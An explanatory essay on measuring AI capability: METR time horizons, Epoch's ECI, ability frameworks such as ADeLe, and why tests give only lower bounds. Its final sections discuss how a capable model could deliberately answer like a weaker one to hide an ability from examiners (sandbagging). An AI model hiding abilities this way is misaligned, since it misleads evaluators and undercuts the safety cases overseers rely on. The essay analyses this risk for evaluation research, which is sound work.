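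This method assumes that the longer a task takes people, the harder it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Fithian let the data determine how human time converts into difficulty for AI, instead of assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale. The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Models that can do a three-minute task can usually do a half-hour one, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's horizons were also better than METR's at predicting results not used in the fit.

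### When the hard tasks run out

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To locate it well, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. Suppose a model passes 80% of eight-hour tasks, and the collection contains nothing longer. Its horizon would be about 40 hours if the curve's slope were 0.6, but about 18 hours if the slope were 1.2. Both curves fit the eight-hour results equally well, so the estimate depends heavily on a slope that METR has to infer from much shorter tasks.

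Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) noted that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end of the interval, while the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact.

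The interval is lopsided because of how METR calculates it. METR redraws the set of tasks at random many times, so that some tasks appear twice and others drop out, and fits a new curve each time. A strong model succeeds on many shorter tasks, and almost every redraw includes enough of these successes to keep the estimated horizon from falling far. Its failures are few and mostly among the longest tasks. When a redraw leaves out most of these failures, there is little left to limit the estimate, and the horizon comes out much higher.

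Adding more long tasks narrows the uncertainty. METR doubled their number in its January 2026 revision, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only five of the revised collection's 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimated times for the other 26. No task was longer than 30 hours, and when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

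### New tasks, new trend

METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, is a good test of whether a platform can replace tasks while keeping a continuous record of scores. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Many of the changed or removed tasks had been confusing, incorrectly scored or easy to pass with a trick.

| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
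|---|---|---|
| Whole period from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed large changes to the scaffold. The early part of both trends therefore uses the same old measurements.

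The new tasks considerably raised the estimated speed of recent progress. The doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, so horizons would grow 17-fold in a year rather than tenfold. METR found that the revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Nearly every new estimate was inside the old interval for its model, but together they made the trend line steeper. METR suspects that the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

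METR also changed its testing software at the same time, which could have skewed the comparison. To check, it ran five models on the original tasks with both systems. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o's and o3's scores differed by a statistically significant amount. METR attributes most of the changes in the revised estimates to the tasks and to chance.

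A doubling time means little without its starting date and the version of the test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a doubling time of four months to the original chart, but METR's original figure was about seven months. Four months is close to the revised figure for the years since 2023.

### What the analysis adds

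Analysts can estimate different horizons even from the same tasks and runs. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which had penalised steep slopes and so made every curve a little too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less.

Failing very easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. Models occasionally fail a task that should take a minute, and the S-curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, which is a more sensible response to better results.

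METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for every model, which suggests that METR doesn't have enough data to estimate a separate slope for each.

A few tasks can affect the estimate as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out usually changes a 50% horizon by no more than 10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose problems involve optimising something, which the model is generally good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, which is evidence against contamination. METR takes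 the drop as a sign of how noisy the estimates are.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths it had to estimate fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably rank there partly because their lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

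ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failed human attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as two people usually differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, which makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same amount does not change how quickly they double.

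The doubling time is therefore more reliable than any individual horizon, as long as the errors affect old and new models alike. The new tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 affected them differently. ErnestScribbler suggests another possible exception. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the long tasks would look too short and the estimated trend would be too slow. METR has not published the data needed to check this.

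### Longer tasks and a second scale

METR published its next revision on 20 November 2026, in a study of abilities relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The update keeps the time horizon and adds a second scale, MCI, which has its own statistical model. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, and the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original collection.

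The new tasks are also more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Estimating the horizon requires some failures, and tasks like these produce some again. But they are harder to place on the curve, which requires a clear success or failure and a measure of how long the task takes a person. Two competent researchers might disagree about whether an evaluation is useful, and could take very different amounts of time to design a good one. Timing people on the longest tasks may be impractical, so the top of the scale will probably depend on estimates even more than before.

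### Units without a natural size

Even a perfect fit would not show how much more able one model is than another. Epoch AI calls an ECI value "an abstract number". The formula depends only on differences between ability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling every difference and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

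*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that scores may give the order of models but not the distances between them. A higher score usually indicates a better model, but one small step on a benchmark could correspond to a large gain in ability, and another to almost none. Item response theory makes the distances consistent across tests, but only by assuming a particular shape of curve. A different shape would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others without changing the order of the models.

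The time horizon is easier to explain than an ECI score, but it depends on which people were timed and on which tasks. METR timed people who had no prior knowledge of each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. There is a separate dispute about how well they describe ordinary jobs.

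The choice of unit matters most when people ask whether progress is accelerating. If four successive models have horizons of one, two, four and eight hours, the gains in hours keep growing, but the gains in doublings are constant. The answer would differ again on Fithian's curve, which makes some doublings much harder than others. A model family that improved at a steady rate in Fithian's units would rise quickly from 2 minutes to 30 on METR's chart and then appear to slow down.

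*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses the ECI scale to look for sudden accelerations in AI progress, which could happen if AI systems sped up AI research. Epoch AI acknowledges that the method handles only the simple case in which the pace changes at a single moment, whereas a real acceleration could be gradual. The method also measures pace in ECI points. An acceleration on that scale is strong evidence that models are passing tests at a faster rate, but how much ability each point represents is a matter of definition.

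The two scales roughly agree. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 amount to four doublings, or a sixteenfold longer horizon. The conversion is useful for estimating the time horizon of a model that has only an ECI score. However, both scales rely heavily on tasks that a program can mark, so they could be wrong about other tasks in the same way.

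## The case for measuring abilities instead of tasks

A time horizon or an ECI score summarises a model's results on tasks that someone has already built and run, but people usually want to know how the model will do on other tasks. A hospital considering a model for checking prescriptions learns little from its scores on software exercises and olympiad problems, and fresher exercises wouldn't help much. Even within one benchmark, an average score doesn't show which problems a model will get wrong. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that scored 79.8% on problems from AIME. That score is even less informative about how the model will do on other mathematics tests.

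Zhou and colleagues object that a score depends on the test as much as on the model. An ability would be a property of the model alone. Testers could combine it with a description of what a new task requires to predict whether the model will succeed and to explain its failures. This matters most for AGI because, if a limited number of abilities underlie the many tasks a general system might face, testers could measure those abilities and infer how the system would perform on the tasks.

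### Universal intelligence and the anytime test

The most ambitious version of this idea measures a single ability. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent, π, as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

An environment here is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. If one environment's shortest program is ten bits longer than another's, its weight is 1,024 times smaller.

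An agent gets a high score by doing well in many environments it knows nothing about in advance. The weighting also rewards an agent for guessing the simplest rule consistent with its experience, because that guess will more often be right. The definition doesn't mention people, language or school subjects, so it applies equally to a human, a crow and a computer program.

Nobody can calculate the score because there are infinitely many environments, the agent may need unlimited time to collect its reward, and no program can compute K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, for every environment. K also depends on the programming language, and the choice of language matters most for the simple environments, which receive most of the weight in the score.

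José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to turn the definition into a test that people could administer. Their *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) describes an "anytime" test, which testers can stop whenever they like, though a longer test gives a better estimate. The test samples a finite number of environments and replaces K with a measure that also counts the program's running time, which makes complexity computable. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the environments are balanced so that random behaviour earns zero on average. The test starts with very simple environments and short sessions. The next environment is more complex if the agent earns positive rewards and simpler if it earns negative ones. Sessions grow longer as the test goes on, so slow agents eventually have time to show what they can do, and fast agents still reach harder environments quickly.

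This version isn't practical as written either. Finding an environment's complexity still means searching through a number of programs that doubles with every extra bit. Testers also have to choose how to generate environments, and most simple random programs produce dull ones. When Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified version to 20 people and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, in 2011, the algorithm did about as well as the humans, so the test was missing most of what people mean by intelligence.

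Legg and Hernández-Orallo went on to more practical projects. Legg co-wrote Google DeepMind's framework for measuring progress towards AGI, and Hernández-Orallo helped develop the method that Zhou and colleagues describe. Both projects divide intelligence into several abilities and use tests that people can actually write.

### Profiles drawn from human psychology

Google DeepMind's framework lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues define each faculty by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, so the same tests can apply to brains and neural networks.

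In the protocol proposed by Burnell and colleagues, testers first run the system on many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats so that a quirk of one format doesn't decide the result. Next they give a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally they work out what share of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. This produces a cognitive profile, which might put a system at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on any faculty to struggle with at least some real work. They would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, because no practical sample of tasks captures the full range of human ability.

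Tools complicate the first step. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, because that is what people use. But if a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They leave the decision about whether to allow tools to be made separately for each test.

To fill the gaps in existing benchmarks, Google DeepMind ran a contest with Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. Burnell and colleagues invited outsiders to write tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with $200,000 in prizes. One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) describes GAUGE as measuring how well a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer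 when unsure. A test of stated confidence alone would miss a model that reports its uncertainty accurately but then acts as if it were certain.

Turn Bench, a set of simple games whose conditions change partway through, won a prize for executive functions. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes a run in which a Claude Haiku model recognised that it had made a critical mistake by starting a farm it could no longer finish in time, but decided it had to finish what it had started and kept building. This shows much more about the failure than a low score would. Human testing was limited to five people, who found the games trivial. The protocol calls for a large, representative sample, and assembling one for every test is likely to cost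 more than writing the games did.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people. Each ability contributes up to 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. The framework specifies what to test rather than providing a fixed dataset, and anyone can assess a model by hand using the best tests available at the time.

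| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

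The scores are from 2025, and current models would probably do better. The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. Between the two models, the mathematics score rose from 4% to the maximum, while the score for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what is learned, stayed at zero.

The Tong test, from the Chinese research institute BIGAI, uses child development as its reference. BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* names six dimensions: vision, language, cognition, motion, learning and value. Its published ranking of 2025 models is based on everyday jobs in a simulated home, such as setting tables and tidying rooms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest average, 24.53 points. It scored 68.1 on selecting gifts, 48.0 on counting objects and only 3.3 on understanding buttons. These results show that a model can discuss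 advanced mathematics and still be poor at household jobs, but they don't provide a separate score for each of the six dimensions. BIGAI groups the scores under object understanding, spatial intelligence and social activity, and one household job can draw on several dimensions.

### ADeLe: tasks and models on the same scales

The frameworks above measure models, but to predict success on a new task, testers must also measure the task. This is the main innovation of ADeLe, the method of Zhou and colleagues, which rates tasks on 18 scales. Each scale starts at 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, and has no upper limit, although the current descriptions stop at "5 or above". Eleven scales cover general abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge.

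The remaining two scales cover other things that make a question hard. One is how unusual the question is, because a model may remember a common one. The other is volume, because ten easy additions that all have to be correct are harder than one, although they require no more mathematical ability. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same paper, illustrate the ratings with a classic psychological test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. The question might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

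A guide describes every level of every scale and gives three example questions for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o used it to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which would have been very expensive with human raters. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on consensus ratings. On an agreement index where 0.7 usually counts as good, the people averaged 0.83 with each other, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their consensus.

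Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. To measure a model's logical reasoning, for example, they took the questions at each level of that scale and left out any that demanded more of another ability. They plotted the model's success rate against the level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. The curve resembles those of item response theory, but a question's difficulty comes from the written guide and not from other models' scores, so adding or removing models doesn't change the estimate.

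The ratings also show what existing benchmarks measure. Zhou and colleagues required a benchmark to contain a good range of levels on the abilities its designers claimed to test, and low levels on all others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria. MedCalcBench, for instance, is supposed to test medical calculation, but its questions varied mainly in how much attention they required.

Measuring abilities helps with the old argument over whether language models can reason. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Each side of the argument could cite one of these scores as proof. On ADeLe's scales, the model's quantitative reasoning is at 4.5 and its logical reasoning at 4.3. A typical GSM8K question requires levels 2 and 1 respectively, while the hard olympiad problems require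 about 4 and sometimes 5, so both scores are consistent with the same level of ability.

### How well does ADeLe predict?

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model to predict which questions it would answer correctly. This predictor takes the 19 numbers that describe a question and estimates the chance of a correct answer. They measured its quality by AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the language model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

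| Questions being predicted | ADeLe ratings | Language model trained to predict from the question's text |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | Drops much further than ADeLe |

The two methods are equally good on familiar tasks, but ADeLe does better on unfamiliar material, which is what it is meant for. Once the questions had been rated, ADeLe's predictor trained in 4 seconds on a laptop chip, while the language model needed 300 hours on a graphics processor. ADeLe's stated probabilities were also reliable, off by an average of about 1 percentage point for familiar tasks and 4 points for new benchmarks.

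An AUROC of 0.75 means that a quarter of such pairs come out in the wrong order. That is useful for sending questions to the model most likely to answer them, but weak support for a high-stakes decision about one task. The decline was also largest for reasoning models, which matter most now. They lost between 0.05 and 0.11 on new benchmarks compared with familiar tasks, while other models lost between 0.01 and 0.06. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of varied and very hard questions, and expect a better collection to close much of the gap.

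Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a popular account, overstates the result by reporting about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The matching figure in the paper appears to be an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's success on familiar tasks, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions. On new tasks the AUROC was 0.85. Accuracy and AUROC can differ greatly. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success would be 71% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

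Accurate predictions also do not prove that all 18 scales measure separate abilities. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues found that six of them predicted almost as well as the full set. The others may still help explain a failure, but the evidence for treating them as distinct comes mainly from how people and GPT-4o interpret the guides.

ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, so in principle a model can't saturate them, but few of its questions are above level 5. The best of the 15 models tested already answered a fair share of level 5 questions correctly, and the strongest of them, OpenAI's o1, is far behind today's best. The curve for a strong model therefore depends on an assumption, given half the total weight in the fit, that every model fails at level 20. Measuring a current model properly would require new questions at levels 6 and 7, so ADeLe still needs a supply of hard tasks. The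 first version also covers only text questions, with no images, robots or long agent tasks.

Other researchers have begun to build on the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to estimate, before a model answers, the risk that it will fail. In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of ADeLe's secondary authors hopes to add scales for propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and use them in safety tests.

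### Do human categories fit machines?

Psychologists developed their lists of abilities by studying people, who all have similar brains. If people who are good at one memory task tend to be good at another, it makes sense to speak of a memory ability. In a language model, performance on the same two tasks may be unrelated. AI models are also a much less stable population than people. Zhou and colleagues reject lists based on correlations between models for this reason, and they mention two studies a few months apart that found different factors in language models' scores.

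Speed and working memory are the clearest cases of disagreement. They make up a fifth of the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, but the ADeLe preprint calls both "not very insightful" for AI systems. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they still want testers to measure it. A slow answer often means hard thinking in people, but *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) points out that with a language model it may mean that the server is busy. Without these two abilities, GPT-5 would have 50 of the remaining 80 points, or 62.5%, and GPT-4 would stay at about 27%, so leaving them out changes the overall score by a few points at most.

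Machines may also have abilities that no list of human abilities includes. Burnell and colleagues give the example of perceiving the world by LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers, and they expect more such abilities to appear. They also think some parts of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for AI. Their list of ten faculties is still useful for judging whether a system is AGI. If AGI means matching people, a system that clearly lags behind people on one of the ten faculties doesn't qualify, however unusual its other abilities are. How well the categories fit the machine matters much more for predicting what it will do at work.

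The link between abilities and performance at work has the least evidence behind it. Psychologists have decades of data relating people's test scores to their job performance, and zxsimon notes that little such data exists for language models. zxsimon also concedes that Turn Bench hasn't been shown to predict anything about practical use, and finds it "weird" to describe language models as having cognitive abilities at all. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to demonstrate how each faculty affects practical performance, and that cognitive tests can't replace tests of the actual job.

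Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, argues that tests based on intuitions about intelligence have a poor record. Researchers chose board games, conversation and abstract puzzles because these seemed to require general intelligence, then built systems that did well at them but couldn't do a whole human job. Hawkins would rather test whether a system can do something of recognised value under controlled conditions. For example, testers could train a system only on text from before the Bitcoin white paper, give it the earlier work that the paper drew on, and see whether it can devise something equivalent.

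This is a serious objection to any single test of intelligence. It is weaker against ADeLe, which Zhou and colleagues judged by its predictions on unseen benchmarks. But those benchmarks were still sets of questions, so they don't answer Hawkins's question about jobs.

### Why do scores rise together?

A single number such as the ECI works as well as it does because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, even in unrelated subjects. This is surprising if abilities are separate. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. There may be a general factor behind the scores, as IQ is supposed to be in people. Or developers may work on many subjects at once, for instance by buying training data for each, so that all the scores go up with every release even though the improvements are largely unrelated.

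The correlation doesn't show which of them is right, because any two abilities that improve with each generation of models will be correlated in a sample that mixes old models with new ones. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated for a similar reason, since both increase with age.

A better test uses tasks that developers had no reason to train for. Epoch AI has a benchmark of puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, and models have improved at these puzzles although they probably never practised the game. Models also do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that some improvement carries over from one subject to another. However, the puzzles may resemble others in the training data, and programming languages are similar to one another, so the results don't show how far improvement carries over.

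Other results suggest that there are several factors, since developers can raise different abilities by different means. In ADeLe, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length improved logical and quantitative reasoning and the modelling of other minds. Epoch AI also has models play a long board game repeatedly to see whether they learn from experience. The models play reasonably well from the start but have improved little or not at all with practice, despite their progress in other areas.

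Most plausibly, some general improvement exists and developers' choices add a good deal to the correlation, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. The answer affects what a platform should do, because a high index would be a fair guide even to untested abilities if the general factor is strong. If the correlation comes mostly from developers' choices, the index is a guide only to the subjects they work on and could mislead people about the rest.

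### What a score assumes

Jo and Wilson think that evaluators can't avoid these questions by reporting plain scores. Treating an average as a measure of ability already assumes a theory, which in its simplest form is

observed score = true score + random error

The error must average out to zero and be unrelated to the person's ability. This is a reasonable assumption for people, who have good and bad days. According to Jo and Wilson, AI systems systematically violate it, because their results shift with the wording of a question, the model's settings and whatever else is in the prompt. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly on average across all natural phrasings, but only 60% with the phrasing one benchmark uses. Running that benchmark a thousand times would give a very precise score of 60%. Only varying the phrasing would reveal the error, and most benchmarks phrase each question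 only one way.

A theory also has to specify how abilities combine. To work out 3 + 4 − 1, a child needs both addition and subtraction, and excelling at one doesn't make up for lacking the other. Other problems can be solved in several ways, and any one of the relevant skills is enough. Jo and Wilson show that different theories lead to different conclusions from the same benchmark results. They don't claim that one theory is always best, but ask evaluators to state and defend their choice on an "Evaluation Card" published with the scores.

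The proposals in this section combine abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores for ten abilities, so a system with perfect marks on nine and no long-term memory storage would score 90%. They wouldn't call it AGI, but the score makes it look close. In the simplest use of ADeLe, testers compare each of a model's abilities with what a task demands and expect failure if any ability falls well short. By that reasoning, the same system would fail every task that depends on remembering last week's work, which includes most jobs.

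## The case that testing cannot rule an ability out

Whether evaluators count solved tasks or measure underlying abilities, they reason from what a model did during a test. A success proves an ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators hadn't found the right set-up, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Evaluators can't try every combination of prompt, scaffold and training, so on this view a test score is only a minimum. More effort can raise that minimum but can't show how far the model's real ability exceeds it.

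This matters most when a developer justifies a release by saying that the model can't help anyone build a weapon, because that is a claim about the most the model can do.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Safety cases for AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often include the premise that a model probably can't cause harm with a dangerous ability it never showed in testing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reject this premise in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They accept that tests can establish a lower bound on what a system can do. But they argue that current kinds of tests can't establish an upper bound, however thorough they are, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has drawn out everything the system can do.

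The main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a computer security benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The 5% result had therefore understated the model's ability by a factor of at least 14.

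*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a METR finding that, on some agent tasks, changing the elicitation method made much more difference than changing the model version. A claim about a model's ability that leaves out the elicitation method therefore describes only how the model performed in one test set-up.

Testing the parts of a dangerous task separately doesn't rule out the ability to do the whole task. Models can pick up skills from material in the prompt, so a model that narrowly fails at every part of an attack might carry out the whole attack after reading a few examples.

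A test score also sets a lower bound on a model's ability only for tasks like those in the test. If a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard security test, evaluators can expect about 60% on other questions drawn from the same pool, but real attacks don't come from that pool. A success counts only if the model hadn't seen the question in training and didn't exploit a loophole in the grader.

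Barnett and Thiergart apply their argument differently to different dangers. When the danger is that people misuse a model, evaluators don't need to find everything it could do, only to be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. They may have an advantage, since a developer can give them a version without safety training or let them train the model for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or the developer publishes them. Evaluators may also be less skilled than the hackers of a powerful state. Barnett and Thiergart think that tests could assess the risk of misuse in principle, but that today's tests almost certainly miss important abilities.

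A system that might act on its own against its developers' wishes is much harder to assess, because evaluators have to be better at bringing out its abilities than the system is at using them. Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to ensure that.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) sensibly concludes that a developer should publish its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, along with the conditions under which it got them. It also regards the elicitation gap as the best argument for restricting access to a model, because a developer can't tell what other people will get it to do.

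### An examiner who sees only the answer

Evaluators may be able to reduce poor elicitation by working harder on the model, but *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues that the examiner can also limit what a test finds, and that in some cases no amount of work on the model will help.

An examiner might mark solutions to mathematics problems by reading only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning above it may be valid or flawed, so there are 20 kinds of solution. The examiner can distinguish only ten, because a valid and a flawed solution that both end in 7 look the same. Mahran uses the term "partition" for an agent's grouping of inputs it can't tell apart.

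Mahran's basic test is the echo test. The examiner sends a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to the examiner as what it sent. Suppose three models take the test:

- Model A reads both the reasoning and the answer.
- Model B reads only the answer.
- Model C reads only the answer, and mistakes an 8 for a 3.

Given any solution that ends in 7, A and B can both reply with a valid solution that ends in 7. They can pass all 20 cases with identical replies, so the examiner never learns that A can also judge the reasoning. But C gives the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8, so it must fail on one of them.

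Mahran proves that this holds in general. A model that makes all of the examiner's distinctions can pass the echo test, but a model that misses one will fail if the examiner tries both of the inputs it confuses. A pass shows that the model is at least as discerning as the examiner, but not how much more discerning it is. No other test that this examiner can grade would show more about the model's distinctions.

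Failing a test shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model was trying to pass. Model A perceives a distinction that C doesn't, so A could easily ignore it and give C's replies on purpose, but C couldn't give A's. If A copies C exactly, nobody can tell them apart by their replies. An examiner who treated failure as a sign of hiding would wrongly accuse C, which really lacks the ability, and would clear a version of A that hides its extra ability by answering like B.

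A second examiner who reads the reasoning lets a cooperative Model A prove that it reads the reasoning too. But if A keeps answering with valid solutions to hide this, it fails on every flawed one, just as B does, and the examiners still don't know whether A is hiding an ability or lacks it. Mahran concludes that a safety case must assume a model's cooperation if it argues from behaviour alone that the model lacks an ability.

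The proof relies on strong assumptions. A model's reply depends only on what it perceives in the current input, so it has no memory of earlier questions. It makes each distinction fully or not at all. The guarantee of catching a weaker model also requires the examiner to try every input, which is impossible in practice. And the theory is about distinctions, which are necessary for a task but not sufficient. For example, a program that copies its input passes the echo test without understanding anything.

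Mahran also shows only that perfect imitation is possible, not that any system does it. To copy a weaker model exactly, a system would have to predict that model's response to every possible input, including its typical mistakes. For a model with no reason to hide anything, a poor scaffold is the more realistic worry. The theory precisely identifies the premise missing from arguments that infer inability from failure. Evaluators need some reason to believe that the model was trying, and the test can't provide it.

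### When there are no failures left

In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, METR researcher Lawrence Chan explains that AI companies implicitly rely on low scores to justify releasing their models. If a model can't even pass a biology quiz, it presumably can't help someone make a biological weapon. A low score doesn't strictly prove anything about the most the model can do, but the argument is reasonable as long as the model clearly fails at something much easier than the dangerous task.

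Arguments from inability depend on tasks that models fail, and those are running out. The biology benchmark Lab-Bench came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Around the start of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, predicted that these arguments would stop working within a year.

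That was about right for at least one ability. Anthropic had used tests to show that its earlier models couldn't fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached the top of those tests, so Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do the job. They said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders have good reason to be wary when a developer surveys its own staff about its product.

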